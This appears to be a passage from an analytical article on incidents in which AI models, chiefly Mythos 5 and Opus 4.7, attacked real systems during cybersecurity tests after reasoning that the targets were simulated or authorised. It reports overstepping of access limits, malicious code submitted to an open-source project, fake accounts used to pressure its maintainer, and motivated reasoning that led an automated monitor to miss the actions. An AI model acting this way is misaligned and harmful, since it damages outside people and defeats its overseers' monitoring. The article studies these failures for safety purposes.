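These experiments have limits too. Another Claude model made up the outside world's responses, and the edited transcripts may have seemed odd. The restarted copies also inherited a history of questionable actions, which may have encouraged more of them. Other language models classified most of the outputs, and the researchers couldn't check every classification. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

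Restarting a model can also show how much luck was involved. When researchers repeatedly restarted the research model from the point where it had decided to stop, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the same considerations determined its choice each time, it might never have stopped. The July report treated the original decision to stop as a sign that more advanced models behave better. Judging the model by that one real run was a mistake similar to judging a training method by one random seed.

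### How the three models differed

Anthropic studied three models in depth, and each made a different error.

| Model | What it said it believed | Was this supported? | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Poorly, and it ran no systematic test | A flat statement that the system was real, or a very recent reminder of the scope |
| Research model | The internet was a complete replica | Partly, by tests with mixed results | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
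| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | The company was real, but nothing showed that it had agreed | A clear notice that access was forbidden |

The research model has the best excuse for its belief. After its assigned target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and some signs were misleading, such as implausibly fast replies. Even so, its reading of the evidence was biased. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while a fresh copy that saw the same items separately judged that 66% did. When the researchers later suggested that it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time.

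The model also had a reason to keep looking for simulated targets, because it had no way to give up. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. For this model, the option to stop would probably have prevented the attack.

When asked whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 correctly answered yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also answered that it was authorised to enter the system, because the system was reachable and had the right name. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often the model acted against the company (69% before, 67% after), as one would expect if it already thought the company was real. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A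 firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

Opus 4.7 acted on its belief about permission but had hardly examined it. In just 1.5% of reruns, it questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time, without needing any new facts, that nobody had.

### Caution when the belief is sincere

Even if all three models sincerely believed what they said, they could have been careless, just as Menlove's honest confidence in his haystack did not excuse him. The caution they owed depends on how likely the belief was to be wrong and how much harm the error would cause.

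Mythos 5 gave a 5% chance that its target was real. By the same reasoning as for missed cancers and false alarms, going ahead at 5% makes sense only if attacking a real target is less than 19 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise. When Opus 4.7 was asked to divide 100% among three explanations of its target, it gave an average of 25% to a real company unconnected with the exercise. At 25%, the attack would have to be less than three times as bad as abandoning the exercise. Breaking into strangers' systems is surely far more than 19 times as bad as leaving a test unfinished, so both attacks were unreasonable by the models' own estimates.

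Only very strong evidence that the target wasn't real could justify such an attack. If, based on the evidence, the chance of a real target had been one in a million, continuing might have been reasonable, and hitting a real target would have been a reasonable error. Nothing in these transcripts supports that much confidence.

Comparison with other models also suggests that the error was avoidable. The researchers gave eight other models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 declined to go ahead on the next turn about 23% of the time. Most of the others declined 53–67% of the time, Opus 4.8 about 80%, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 every time. Some of them were older models, so Mythos 5 can't blame its error on the information in the transcript or on the state of the technology. (One turn is a short test, though, and the other models may have found it easier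 to abandon a plan that wasn't theirs.)

### The UK AI Security Institute's study

UK AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July, during a test in which it had deliberately left internet access open. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

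The institute took longer than Anthropic to reach a verdict. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated replays to try to answer that question.

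The researchers started from a summary of the transcript just before the model submitted the code. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as a note that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Some copies of the model continued the task for up to 50 turns, and others answered direct questions about it. Comparing the two groups shows how the beliefs a model states differ from the beliefs it acts on.

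When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of attack could be from about 3% to 31%.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one flat statement stopped the model from publishing its package. The difference may be that Anthropic's statement came right before the model's next action, while the clarifications were spread through a long summary. That would fit the way the scope reminders wore off.

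Other models had the same gap. Six of the seven that the institute compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The wording of the question mattered here too, since only three models showed a clear gap when they were asked whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that the maintainer was simulated, all of which they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 argued in 90% of its answers that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was not a real person, although many human programmers use such assistants. It used more of these arguments than any other model tested, and more as its attack went on. Yet when another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these attacks, it found that the new evidence was against any link between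 the maintainer and the exercise in 18 attacks, and supported such a link in only 1.

The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, partly because every invalid argument favoured continuing. That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and one would expect bad arguments to support the false conclusion even if the model had no motive. The increase during the attack is more persuasive, because the new evidence mostly pointed the other way.

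In another test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. Newer Claude models also recognised more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% is also hard to interpret.

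### What the testers and the developer could have known

Careless behaviour by a model doesn't excuse the people who ran the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had checked every path to the internet before the tests began. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website. The missing precautions would have taken little effort compared with the harm they could prevent, so Hand's formula counts heavily against omitting them.

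Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction is better because it applies whether or not the model can reach the internet, while a false claim gives the model a reason to misread what it sees. But scope reminders lost much of their effect within three turns, and Mythos 5's run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction can't replace a sealed network.

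Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic later tried on the transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when given its reasoning, but about 50% without it. The July report had made much the same mistake. Reviewers should probably judge an agent's actions before reading its explanation of them.

The UK institute made mistakes of its own. Cyber Daily reports that it had set up its tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It had also not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and disabled safeguards attacked real targets. Willison wrote this afterwards, but the general danger of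 giving an attacking agent open internet access was foreseeable, even if the fake accounts were not. The Record reports that the institute said its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

Anthropic's decisions during training are harder to judge. Many training tasks are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. That assumption works in training but fails elsewhere, and the developer is better placed than the model to prevent it. Anthropic had early versions of training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them, and released the one without. Employees found that version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, within the normal variation between runs.

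Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake due to imperfect information. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Using that result to condemn the original decision would be hindsight. However, the company had already seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, so it had some reason to run such an experiment before release.

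Whether a careful developer would have done so depends partly on what Anthropic's staff knew and discussed at the time, and Anthropic is not the ideal judge of that. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and will let employees share confidential information with the investigators.
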